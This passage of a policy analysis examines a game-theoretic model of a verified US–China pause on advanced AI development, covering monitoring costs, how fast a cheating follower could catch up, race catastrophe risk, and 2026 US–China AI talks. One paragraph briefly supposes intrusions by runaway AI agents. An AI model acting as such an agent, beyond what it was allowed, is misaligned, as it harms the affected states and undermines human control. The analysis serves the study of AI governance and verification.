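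Rivals that are closer together have more trouble making an agreement work. A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement with it can't start unless monitoring costs fall, though halving them would be enough. If the two countries have equal capabilities, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately, and an agreement is possible only if a small lead does no harm. Gan finds that such an agreement could last until month 12.4 if building a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but could never start if it took six.

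The window shrinks because compute grows. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the shrinkage, and one that froze both countries' compute would stop it. Gan treats the growth as given and doesn't model such a limit. Limiting chips would be expensive, since the same chips serve ordinary customers, but inspectors could monitor a few chip factories more easily than every training run in two countries.

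### How far the dates can be trusted

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and no evidence supports those values, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The shrinking window is more robust, because it appears in every version of the model in which the follower needs any time to catch up.

The cost of monitoring includes only resources and omits the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main obstacle to arms control. In the example, an agreement is possible on the first day only if monitoring costs less than 47*m*, and the assumed cost is 27*m*. If the danger of exposing secrets raised that cost by more than about three-quarters for both countries, they could never agree.

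Leaks would also help the follower catch up. If they made the leader's ideas spread 10% faster, the catch-up time would fall by about 0.6 months under Gan's formula. The research transparency promised in Plan A could have the same effect, though it would also make cheating easier to notice.

Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. If most warnings were wrong, as in the earlier example of a suspected recursion, a country that restarted after every warning would soon end the agreement by mistake. Waiting for confirmation would use up part of the country's window.

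Whether the agreement can hold, and for how long, depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe in a race. Gan's game sets this risk at 40%, but the simulations of the same scenario set it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat works from the beginning, but countries gain so little from the pause that the agreement lasts just 0.1 months at the assumed cost.

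How much safety a pause brings depends on what happens to the country that loses the race. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish the transition can end the danger from the other. The chance is 79% if the other country carries on and finishes its own transition.

The model also depends on a temporary lead being valuable. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen position after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated compute and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms every human expert, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can do serious harm while it is ahead, for instance through cyberattacks.

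This helps explain why Gan's estimate is 12 months, while Astral Codex Ten reported an estimate of more than a decade for a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute. The research that Gan's follower does itself is equivalent to about 1.7% of the leader's compute, so the two projects are similarly weak. But the hidden project has to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while Gan's follower only has to reach a point the leader has already passed, and it can use the leader's ideas.

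Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in the example can hold. It begins with AI at the level of top human experts, whereas Gan's begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Gan assumes that research at the higher level is ten times as fast with the same compute, so a breakout from that level could be much faster. Cheaper monitoring, matched safety research and limits on compute would matter more to Plan A than to the example's shorter pause.

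### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but they have not announced any negotiations on verifying a limit to its development. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is almost the same but uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

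A government that receives an explanation through such a channel has to decide whether to believe it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Access to the developer's records would help answer that, and inspectors of a pause would need the same access. The investor Stephen Wu points out that much depends on whether the agreement defines an "incident" and on who answers the call.

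Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The agreement would also be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Vaynman and Volpe propose marks and auditable decisions for cases like this.

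Two days before the summit began, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In Gan's model, such restrictions give a leader more time to respond to a breakout. They may also make China less willing to open its data centres to American inspectors.

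Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Exchanging testing methods is a much smaller step, but a verified pause would need something like it. If the two countries agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, their inspectors would have to agree on how to measure that level.
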